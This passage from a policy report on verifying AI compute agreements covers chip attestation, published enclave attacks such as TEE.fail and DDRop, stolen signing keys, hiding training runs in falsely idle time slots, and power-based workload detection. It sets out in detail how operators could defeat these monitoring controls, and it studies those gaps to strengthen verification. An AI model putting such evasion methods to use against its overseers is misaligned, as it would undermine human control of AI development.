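2. The inspectorate sends a fresh random number.
3. The device signs the register values, the random number and the root of the latest hour's log.
4. The inspectorate checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the registers with a list of approved values.

Sokolov tested a similar procedure, using the recorded outcome of an AI agent's action in place of the log root. The checking software accepted a genuine report and flagged one from a machine where a value standing in for the AI model had changed. It also rejected an old report sent in reply to a new random number, and a false outcome attached to a valid report. The TPM was software, so the test shows that the procedure works but not that any hardware resists attack.

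Even a genuine report shows only which programs started. Somebody still has to establish that the approved logging program has no flaws. The inspectorate also has to trust the company that made the chip and certified its key.

Attestation also does not establish where the machine is. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection from an attested server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). An operator might similarly use a compliant server to provide the attestation for one that logs nothing.

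### What AI chips and servers offer in 2026

Signed firmware and TPMs are common in servers, and NVIDIA has built attestation into its AI chips since the H100, including the newer Blackwell chips. An H100 can sign a report on its boot code, its firmware and whether it is in *confidential-computing mode*, which protects a customer's data from the machine's owner. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of AI models, relies on the H100's reports. It assumes the hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, including swapping one chip for another.

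These attestation reports do not list the jobs a chip has run or the weights it has held. NVIDIA has not announced firmware that takes the random snapshots in Shavit's design. If it wrote such firmware, an inspectorate could in principle use the existing attestation to check which chips were running it. For chips without attestation, Shavit suggests permanently pairing each one with a host processor that has it.

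Two projects publish the designs of their roots of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, a block of circuitry that chipmakers can build into larger processors. It gives the processor an identity, measures its first firmware and signs reports. Caliptra's second version supports ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature scheme. OpenTitan, which Google started with the engineering organization lowRISC, is a design for a separate security chip, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes chips based on it. Rival governments can search these designs for back doors, but they cannot tell from them what a factory made.

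### Breaks reported in 2025 and 2026

Logging software could also run in an *enclave*, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that enclaves separate the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Shiina and colleagues' disclosure ledger depends on this technology, and they openly assume that the hardware and its makers are trustworthy.

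Academic researchers have since broken important guarantees of all three products. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM in 2025. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated WireTap the same year (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Researchers at the same two universities also developed TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, XCA's *Mior* and *DDRop* followed in 2026, the last describing another physical attack, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues.

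| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Secrecy of data in SGX and SEV-SNP | Less than €50 |
| WireTap | Secrecy of the key behind SGX attestation | Less than $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Secrecy of keys in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on newer servers; authenticity of Intel's attestation | Less than $1,000 |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | Protection against outdated firmware on AMD's EPYC Milan processors | None; software only |
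| Mior | Secrecy and integrity of SEV-SNP memory; authenticity of its attestation | None; software only |
| DDRop | Freshness of memory in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP; authenticity of TDX attestation | $159 |

The $159 figure for DDRop covers parts at a build quantity of ten, but not research or assembly. Even so, it is far below the earlier estimate of about $170,000 that Chuang and colleagues cite for this kind of equipment. Keeping machines fully updated did not prevent these attacks. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel systems with the highest trust status, and DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

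*Freshness* is the guarantee that memory holds the latest data written to it. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare memory without this guarantee to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. A logging program that kept its counter in such memory might continue from an old value without detecting the error.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that undermines AMD's version-dependent keys. Someone running outdated firmware can extract the secret seed from which the processor derives these keys, so a report that the processor is up to date may be false.

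#### How the makers responded

*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel said the research did not change its view that such physical attacks were out of scope, which it had already stated after WireTap and Battering RAM. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption in its current processors. The DDRop researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing.

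AMD's exclusion of physical attacks does not cover Mior or the Milan attack, because neither needs special equipment. It also does not obviously cover Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

Better hardware may be a long way off. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted attacks like TEE.fail, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic. Intel also plans to phase out SGX in favor of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. But TEE.fail and DDRop both forged TDX attestation.

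#### What the attacks leave intact

These attacks let an operator forge new entries or hide that a logging program has stopped running, but they cannot change a hash that the inspectorate already holds.

They also targeted the main processors in servers rather than the AI chips. Chuang and colleagues don't report extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip. An H100's memory shares a package with its processor, so fitting a device between the two would probably be much harder than in an ordinary server. But the researchers did not need NVIDIA's key. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI workloads without enclave protection, which is what a dishonest operator would want to do.

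### When the suspect owns the building

The makers' position is defensible for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company. The cloud company guards its data centers and would lose customers if its staff tampered with the servers. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded places are harder to attack physically. After TEE.fail, some blockchain services began checking that an enclave sits in a trusted cloud, and some are moving to accept only processors on an approved list.

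Under a treaty, the operator and its government are the ones suspected of cheating, and they employ the data center's guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop needs, including dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders. An operator already has this access. It can also buy identical machines, practice on them for years and use an attack only once it works reliably.

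The secret run in the earlier example occupied 314 H100s for a year, which would require 40 servers at eight chips each. If an attack as cheap as DDRop worked against the servers' logging devices, the parts to attack all 40 would cost about $6,400, compared with $9.4 million for the chips.

An operator could also use one stolen key to sign reports for many machines, because the signing software can run anywhere. An inspectorate could limit the damage by registering every machine's key and requiring a separate response from each machine. The operator would then have to extract a key from every machine it wanted to impersonate.

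### Seals, open designs and inspections

Shavit accepted in 2023 that an operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and firmware checks, and proposed catching the tampering afterwards. Shavit argued that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that inspectors could draw random samples from all of them.

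If the operator tampers with 314 of 100,000 chips and inspectors always recognize the signs, inspectors would have to examine about 730 random chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If they recognize tampering only half the time, they would need to examine about 1,470. Inspectors can therefore tolerate imperfect seals as long as they know roughly how often the seals fail.

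The recent attacks weaken the assumption that tampering damages the chip. A DDRop device takes minutes to install and sits beside the memory, not inside the processor, so an operator might remove it before an inspection and leave no mark on the chip. A seal on the chip's package would not help, so the tamper-evident enclosure would have to cover the memory, the connectors and probably the whole server. Because technicians in large data centers replace failed parts every day, inspectors would have to watch each enclosure being opened or check the repair later.

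This approach still has the important advantage of protecting evidence from inside the chip, where training happens. Software-only attacks like Mior are a weaker objection than they seem, because makers can often fix such flaws in later firmware or hardware. But records signed before the fix would remain doubtful.

### Devices that check one another

Cankaya and colleagues conclude that rival states should not have to agree on a trustworthy processor. In their gateway, each side relies only on its own devices and uses the optical splitters to monitor the other's. Before the hashes leave the building, they pass through an operator-controlled device that evens out their timing so that nobody can use it to hide messages. The inspectorate's processor checks that device's output to make sure the hashes have not changed.

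Random numbers need the same treatment. The gateway overwrites certain fields in each network packet with random values so that the operator cannot use them for secret messages. If either side chose the values alone, it could hide messages in them itself. The two sides therefore flip a coin by cryptography:

1. Each side's device picks a random number and sends the other a commitment to it.
2. Once both commitments have arrived, both devices reveal their numbers.
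3. The gateway combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

If the operator's number is 1011 and the inspectorate's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can choose the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's.

Cankaya and colleagues leave the site's physical protection to others, so their approach still needs seals and guards, though for far fewer devices than the building has AI chips.

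### A sabotaged supply chain

Suppose an intelligence service persuades a factory to add a hidden switch to the root of trust in a new AI chip. A secret signal makes the chip stop logging while it continues to report normal operation. Random inspections would not expose this because every chip has the switch. Inspectors would find intact seals and no differences between chips.

With an open design, inspectors could take some chips apart and compare them with the plans. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A factory can alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing the visible layout, or swap a piece of silicon inside the package. No later update can repair such a chip. *Hardware Design and Security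 in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) warns that untrusted manufacturing can compromise a root of trust even when it is a separate piece of silicon, and that malicious components in the same package can bypass it.

Shavit also raises the possibility that the chipmaker and the operator are working together. This is a particular problem for a country that makes its own AI chips, because its government may be able to give orders to both. An operator that imports its chips may instead fear that the foreign maker has built in a way to spy on it.

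With the gateway, sabotage aimed at the operator is easier to catch than sabotage in the operator's favor, because the operator sees everything the inspectorate's processor sends. If the operator's agents had corrupted the inspectorate's supplier, the processor might replace hashes of forbidden traffic with hashes of harmless data, and the operator would notice but not report it.

The inspectorate could install two processors from unrelated suppliers and compare their hashes. An attacker would then have to corrupt both in the same way. Duplicating a simple hashing device costs perhaps a few thousand dollars, whereas putting a second, independent root of trust into every AI chip would require new hardware.

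### A stolen signing key

An operator that extracted the key from an AI chip could sign hashes of a harmless model while the chip trained a forbidden one. A2M would not help, since the operator could use the key to sign a second version of entry 57 outside the device. But if two states compared their copies of the log, the conflicting signatures would prove that something was wrong.

A stolen chip key makes cheating much easier, but the operator would still need a convincing transcript for every forged hash. Other records, such as power readings or network hashes, might contradict a transcript and expose the cheating.

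The theft of a maker's firmware-signing key would do more damage, because every chip that trusted the key would accept firmware that doesn't log. A government could achieve the same result by ordering the maker to sign such firmware. Makers can prepare spare keys, but they can't retire a stolen one until someone discovers the theft. Requiring both the maker and the inspectorate to sign each version would at least ensure that a single theft or order wasn't enough to disable logging.

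A stolen key is less useful against the gateway. An operator that had copied a key from the inspectorate's processor could send false hashes with valid signatures, but the processor would detect hashes on the fiber that it had never computed. Because its only outside connection runs through the operator's timing device, it might have to stop working or store a warning until the next visit. The operator would have to take control of the processor itself to prevent both responses.

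Inspectors could make this risky by replacing processors without notice and dismantling the old ones in their own laboratory. Programmable chips cost about $4,000 each, so destroying one a month would cost about $48,000 a year. If examining the 730 AI chips in the earlier calculation destroyed them, replacing them would cost about $22 million.

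## Unlogged work and missing records

A commitment lets inspectors detect changes to logged entries, but not work that was never logged. Suppose an operator ran two training jobs and logged only one. The logged entry's hash would match, and a replay of that job would reproduce the recorded weights. The hash tree would show no gap, because it reserves no place for an entry the operator never made.

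Completeness, meaning that every computation within the agreement's scope appears in the log, therefore needs evidence from outside the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, splits the auditors' task in two. They have to check that the computing they can observe follows the claimed allocation, and that no computing takes place out of their view. Baker and colleagues further distinguish unexplained work at known data centers from work at hidden ones. With a lodged log, the operator may also fail to produce a record it has committed to. Inspectors can therefore miss work for four reasons:

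- They do not know that the chips or the building exist.
- They know about the chips, but the operator switched off the logging.
- The operator logged the work under a false label, for example a training run as customer service.
- The operator committed to a record but cannot or will not open it.

### One slot for every chip and hour

The main remedy is to account for the chips' time as well as the jobs. The operator declares every chip it owns, and the log has one slot for each chip in each hour. Every slot must contain a job number, a repair or a statement that the chip was idle. If the operator omits a job, it must either leave slots empty, which inspectors can find by counting, or fill them with false entries, which inspectors can test. The sealed map of North Korea used its empty leaves in the same way.

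For 10,000 chips, the operator could build a tree with 10,000 leaves every hour, in order of serial number. To learn what chip 7,312 was doing at 14:00 on March 4, inspectors would ask for leaf 7,312 of that hour's tree and 14 hashes. Over 30 days the log would have

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million slots.

At 100 bytes each, they take up less than a gigabyte, so a computer in the isolated auditing environment could open all of them. It could also check each job's total. Job 1182 used 4,096 chips for 24 hours, so its number should appear in exactly 98,304 slots. If it appears in 120,000, the operator has used a lawful job to cover other work.

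Suppose the operator marks 1% of the slots as idle while those chips work on a secret training run. That gives it 72,000 chip-hours, as much as 100 chips provide in a month. Training rarely reaches a chip's full speed, so assume 40% of 10^15 operations a second:

72,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 10^23 FLOP.

This is about a third of GPT-3's training. In a year the operator could complete four runs of that size.

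Sampling a false idle slot is easier than recognizing it as false. If the log shows 7% of all slots as idle, one idle slot in seven is false, and 20 random draws from the idle slots have a 95% chance of including at least one false slot. But its log entry will contain only the word "idle". Inspectors cannot re-run an idle hour, so they need other evidence from that hour, such as a power reading, network traffic or a snapshot of weights. The agreement could also require the operator to switch off chips it does not need for more than a day, which would leave only short idle periods to explain. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a control regime in which inspectors continuously verify that such chips stay off.

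#### Chips that stop logging

Time slots also help detect chips whose logging the operator has disabled. In Shavit's design, each chip logs a snapshot at random times, about once every ten days on average. If the firmware does this whether or not the chip is busy, about 498 of 10,000 chips will log nothing in a month by chance, and that number will usually vary by only 20 or so. If the operator disables logging on 100 chips, the number with no logs rises to about 593, far outside the normal range. Inspectors can't tell from one chip's missing logs that its logging was disabled, but a total that high gives them reason to ask the operator for an explanation.

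#### Jobs that finish early

Even a log with no false idle time can hide work, because the operator can overstate how long a job took. Suppose the declared jobs would fill all 7.2 million chip-hours at 40% of full speed, but the operator secretly runs them at 45%. The jobs then need only eight-ninths of the time, which leaves 800,000 chip-hours free. That is about 11 times as much as the operator gained by falsely marking 1% of the time as idle.

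Inspectors therefore need to know how fast a job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Replays could help, because re-running a segment of training also shows how long it takes. The comparison is fair only if the inspectors use similar chips and equally good software, and an operator with better software has a reason to keep it secret.

### A database of all workloads

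Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose similar accounting for AI companies. They want companies to slow AI progress by moving computing power from research on more capable models to other uses, such as serving customers. Outsiders would need a way to check that a company had done so.

1. The company keeps a database that accounts for all the GPU-hours it uses. Each entry records the user, the type of chip and the time. Depending on the workload, it also records the model, the data, and a transcript unless the customer's data may not be retained. Research jobs include pointers to any other jobs they started.
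2. The company converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by whether they contribute to AI capabilities. It estimates idle time separately, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.
3. It publishes the shares, for example every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it has classified as not advancing capabilities.
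4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, a company that is not slowing down spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research and 7% sits idle.

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure, but nobody has run such a system. In the blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

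An error of 6% would be tolerable for some rules but not for others. Even with that error, it would be easy to distinguish a company that uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research from one that uses 20%. But if the error is a share of all chip-hours, it amounts to 432,000 chip-hours a month for a company with 10,000 chips, enough for two training runs the size of GPT-3's. For a company with a million chips, it would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a month, which could hide a very large run.

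The remaining risks include executives who lie and conspiracies that leadership does not know about. Dean and Larsen are particularly concerned about companies using computing power elsewhere and misclassifying capabilities research. They recommend that companies explicitly deny doing either in a document that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect a chief executive who faces such penalties to have the figures checked internally.

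#### What lodged commitments would add

A company could submit a Merkle root of the database every hour, or 336 roots (about 11 KB) in each two-week period. It would have to label each job within the hour, before it knew the period's totals or which projects the auditor would sample. Without commitments, a company that had exceeded its research limit could wait until the last day of the period and then relabel some of the work.

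Companies will also need to correct honest mistakes, which they could do by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. An auditor could then see whether the corrections moved work both into and out of capabilities research. If nearly all of them moved work out shortly before a disclosure, the auditor would have reason to look more closely.

Commitments would not reduce errors from jobs that never entered the database, or from jobs with a false label from the start.

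### Checking labels against the work

It is hard to prove that a label is false if the parties do not agree on what it means. Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot give a crisp definition of capabilities research, and they count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Lifland points out that a company could do AI research with a model it offers to customers, then bring the results back in. It could also use another company's model. The company's log would show the research on its own model as customer use, and would not show the research on the other company's model at all.

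Training runs are easier to trace because each one starts from weights whose origin can be logged. Suppose an operator splits a forbidden run into ten jobs, each below the limit, and describes them as unrelated experiments. If it has to log hashes of the weights at the start and end of every job, each job's final hash will match the next job's starting hash. The operator could change one number in the weights between jobs to make the hashes differ, but the next job would then start from weights that no logged job had produced, and the operator would have to explain their origin. The agreement could require every job to start either from random weights fixed by an agreed rule or from weights already in the log. Weights brought in from outside would need their own log entry.

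### What power readings can rule out

Operators control their schedulers and usually the software on their chips, but an inspectorate could install its own power meters. Computing uses energy, so a meter should limit how much work an operator can hide. In November 2026 the mathematician Tom Kimpson led one study and wrote another on how well this works.

#### Measuring the amount of computing

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

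*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀

Here *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the power used for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. Inspectors could calculate *F* from the power meter if *r* were constant, but *r* depends on the numbers the chip multiplies, their format, where they are stored in memory, and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can run the declared work efficiently, let inspectors assume it was inefficient, and use the saved energy for a secret job.

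The energy available limits the hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity, to

*h* × (*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ) / *r*꜀ + Δ*E*₀ / (*r*꜀ × *C*)

where

- *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses;
- *r*ₕᵢ and *r*ₗₒ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation;
- *r*꜀ is the lowest energy per hidden operation;
- Δ*E*₀ is the uncertainty about the energy for everything else;
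- *C* is the number of operations the chip could perform in the period.

Suppose the declared work takes up half the capacity. Each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and each hidden one uses at least 0.8. Ignoring the last term, the operator could hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 25% of capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

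Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in the number format of the declared work, and a chip can do more operations in a less precise format. A real operator might not be able to meet all the worst-case assumptions at once, but an actual schedule that used the same energy as honest work still hid at least 41%. Under the most restrictive conditions, including the right to re-run the declared work at a known operating point, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

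If the 5.9% figure also applied to the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, the operator could hide about 1.5 × 10^24 operations a month, nearly 15 times what it could hide by marking 1% of the time as idle. The study also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work ran, which inspectors would have to establish by other means.

Meters are much better at exposing false idle time. On a chip that the operator has declared idle, *h* is zero and the first term disappears, so the operator cannot attribute the secret job's power use to inefficient lawful work. The inspectorate needs a meter on each server or chip, because a single meter for the building would combine the 100 secretly busy chips with thousands of lawful ones, and uncertainty about the lawful chips' power use could easily mask the extra consumption.

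#### Recognizing the kind of work

The second study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), tested whether readings of a chip's supply current show what kind of work it is doing. Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a trained model). A detection program, trained only on readings from permitted work, flagged anything that differed.

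The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In one disguise, training and inference alternated on the chip, and in another they ran at the same time. In a continuous test, the program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

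The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the program was in alarm during 99.97% of the idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake at once. Including training in the reference was more dangerous, because adding 90 seconds of it to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one of the side-by-side runs. The program raised no extra alarms and still flagged ordinary training, so a test with a known training job would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to make sure the operator ran only permitted work during the recording. They could also record the reference on their own hardware, as Baker and colleagues propose, but the program would then have to work on chips other than the ones it had learned from.

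The test used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the program. At one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 800,000 a month. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even a rate a thousand times lower would give inspectors about 27 false alarms a day. Inspectors could use an alarm to choose which log slots to challenge without treating it as evidence of a violation.

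### Chips missing from the inventory

All this accounting starts from the number of chips the operator declares. If the operator owns 10,100 chips but declares 10,000, every slot in the log can be accurate while the other 100 are used to train a model in another building.

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It has located the facilities for 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

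Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden site just below that size could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month at 40% of full speed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, finding hidden sites will become infeasible before other enforcement tasks do. Smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size.

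New chips are easier to control because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory onward, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

#### Counting chips on site

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. US export filings do not provide this record, because they show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has. An operator could submit a commitment to its full list of serial numbers and locations, and log every later sale, move or disposal. It could not then change the list to match what inspectors found.

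Serial numbers can mislead too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, they put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to deceive inspectors after the real machines had left.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. Inspectors could also demand the return of a randomly chosen chip at short notice. For a remote check, they could have a chip sign a fresh random number with its own key, which a replica could not do. The real chip might respond over a network from another country, but the distance would delay its reply. Avellar and Grunewald also examine measuring such delays from trusted servers.

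#### Many small sites

An operator could also divide a secret run among many small sites and connect them over the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to pause AI development, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that such a network would be highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI suggests that the United States and China carry out random inspections and inspect suspicious sites, because evidence at one site could lead to the rest. It acknowledges that an operator could make the other sites harder to trace by disguising the connections and adding misleading traffic. The argument seems strongest for networks with many sites, since each additional site gives inspectors another chance to find the network and requires more people to keep the secret.

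### When a record is missing

An operator that opens a false record gives inspectors evidence against itself. If it can instead claim the record was lost and face no penalty, it will do so for every record that could incriminate it. Missing records must therefore carry a penalty.

Baker and colleagues mention that the parties could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal a procedural violation in itself. The second rule is easier to apply because nobody has to decide what the record would have shown. Both rules work better if the parties agree on the consequences beforehand, because after a failed challenge each government will prefer the interpretation that suits it.

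The penalty could depend on how much work is missing. If an agreement limits total training, it could count every chip-hour without a record as training. An operator that lost the records for job 1182 would lose 98,304 chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, from its allowance. An honest operator could tolerate an occasional deduction and would have a good reason to keep spare copies of its records. Deliberately losing the record of a forbidden job would gain an operator nothing, provided the time slots showed the job's true size. This rule does not help with a ban on certain training data, since even a small job can break such a ban.

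#### Allowing for accidents

Honest operators will also fail some challenges because hardware fails. A single flipped bit ended the public log Yeti 2022. A dishonest operator could blame such faults for records it deleted, so the parties need to know how often records go missing by accident.

Suppose an honest operator loses one record in 10,000. A dishonest operator loses records at the same rate, but also has one false record in 1,000 and claims to have lost any false record that inspectors ask for. Inspectors issue 3,200 random challenges to each operator.

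| Missing records needed to start an investigation | Chance of investigating the honest operator | Chance of investigating the dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 97% |
| 2 | 4% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 68% |

Investigating every missing record would subject the honest operator to a needless investigation after about one inspection in four. Waiting for a second missing record would avoid most of these false alarms and still catch the dishonest operator 87% of the time. The best threshold depends on how often records are lost by accident, so operators would have to run the system for some months to measure this before the agreement took effect. They might exaggerate their losses during this trial to obtain a generous allowance, so inspectors should compare the figures with those from similar data centers.

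The calculation treats each loss as a separate event, but one broken disk can destroy thousands of records. An operator could also put all its false records on one disk and wreck it. Inspectors therefore have to examine what caused the losses as well as count them.

#### Telling a fault from cheating

A staged procedure would let the parties settle most faults quickly and keep intrusive measures for the rest. It might work like this:

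1. The operator regularly re-reads its archive and reports any damage before inspectors choose their challenges.
2. If it fails a challenge, it has a day to find another copy. Technicians also test for simple faults, such as a flipped bit.
3. Within a week, it hands over the broken disk and its repair records. The auditing environment checks other records from the same hours, including network hashes and power readings.
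4. If the cause is still unclear, inspectors visit the site and interview staff. A joint commission decides by a fixed date. If it cannot agree, the missing hours count as training.

The timing of a damage report is useful evidence. Before the random draw, an operator does not know which records it will have to open. An operator with false records would therefore have to report all of them as damaged to be safe, which would raise its loss rate and attract attention. If it reports damage only after inspectors ask for a record, its explanation is less credible. An honest operator that re-reads its archive every month should rarely have to report damage that late.

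The last stage needs a default outcome because investigators may never establish intent. Iran and the IAEA, for example, never settled what happened to the camera memory at Karaj. Without a default, an operator could benefit from prolonging the investigation.

Both sides could misuse the procedure. An operator could cause harmless faults to learn how inspectors respond, and an inspectorate could call every fault suspicious to gain access to a rival's data center. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. The parties would probably limit the number of visits a year, so inspectors would have to leave some suspicions unresolved.

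### How much certainty is enough

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over such a number in 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. As Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not calculations by technical experts. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

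Skeptics can argue from this history that inspectors can prove a forbidden run took place but cannot rule one out, because ten years of matching records are consistent with a secret data center that nobody found. Daley adds that better technology may not resolve the dispute. More powerful analysis detects more violations, but it also lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same data, so the inspected state has a reason to disclose less. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more proof.

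The usual reply is that an agreement needs deterrence, not proof, because a covert adversary complies once the consequences of exposure look too severe. Avellar and Grunewald argue similarly that an export-control check that smugglers can evade is still useful if it makes evasion more costly.

Several weak checks can also add up. Suppose a secret run has a 30% chance of showing up in power readings, a 30% chance of failing a challenge and a 20% chance of being reported by an employee. If these chances are independent, the probability of detection is

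1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 61%.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent, which may be optimistic when a state controls the building, the power supply and the staff. If one operation can defeat all three checks, the probability could be much lower than 61%.

Lodged records also prolong the risk that a cheating operator will be caught. Suppose an engineer defects in 2031 with the real schedule for March 2027. The inspectorate can demand the slots for those days. The operator cannot revise them to fit the engineer's account, so it has to open the false entries or refuse. Without commitments, it could produce a new set of records and accuse the engineer of forgery.

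Late detection deters cheating only if the penalty still matters when it is imposed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a plan in which states would destroy the computing power of a country that broke an agreement. It warns that detection within days could be too slow if AI systems were already improving themselves very rapidly. It also says high reliability would be very difficult to achieve, especially if the cheating state can set millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses. Hourly commitments would not solve this problem, because inspectors learn nothing about a false entry until they open it or receive other evidence.

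The standard for success therefore depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If a secret run would take a year and bring a modest advantage, a good chance of exposure within a few months may be enough to deter it. If a few days of secret computing could bring a lasting lead, deterrence may fail. Daley notes that a state expecting such a lead would have little reason to agree to monitoring.
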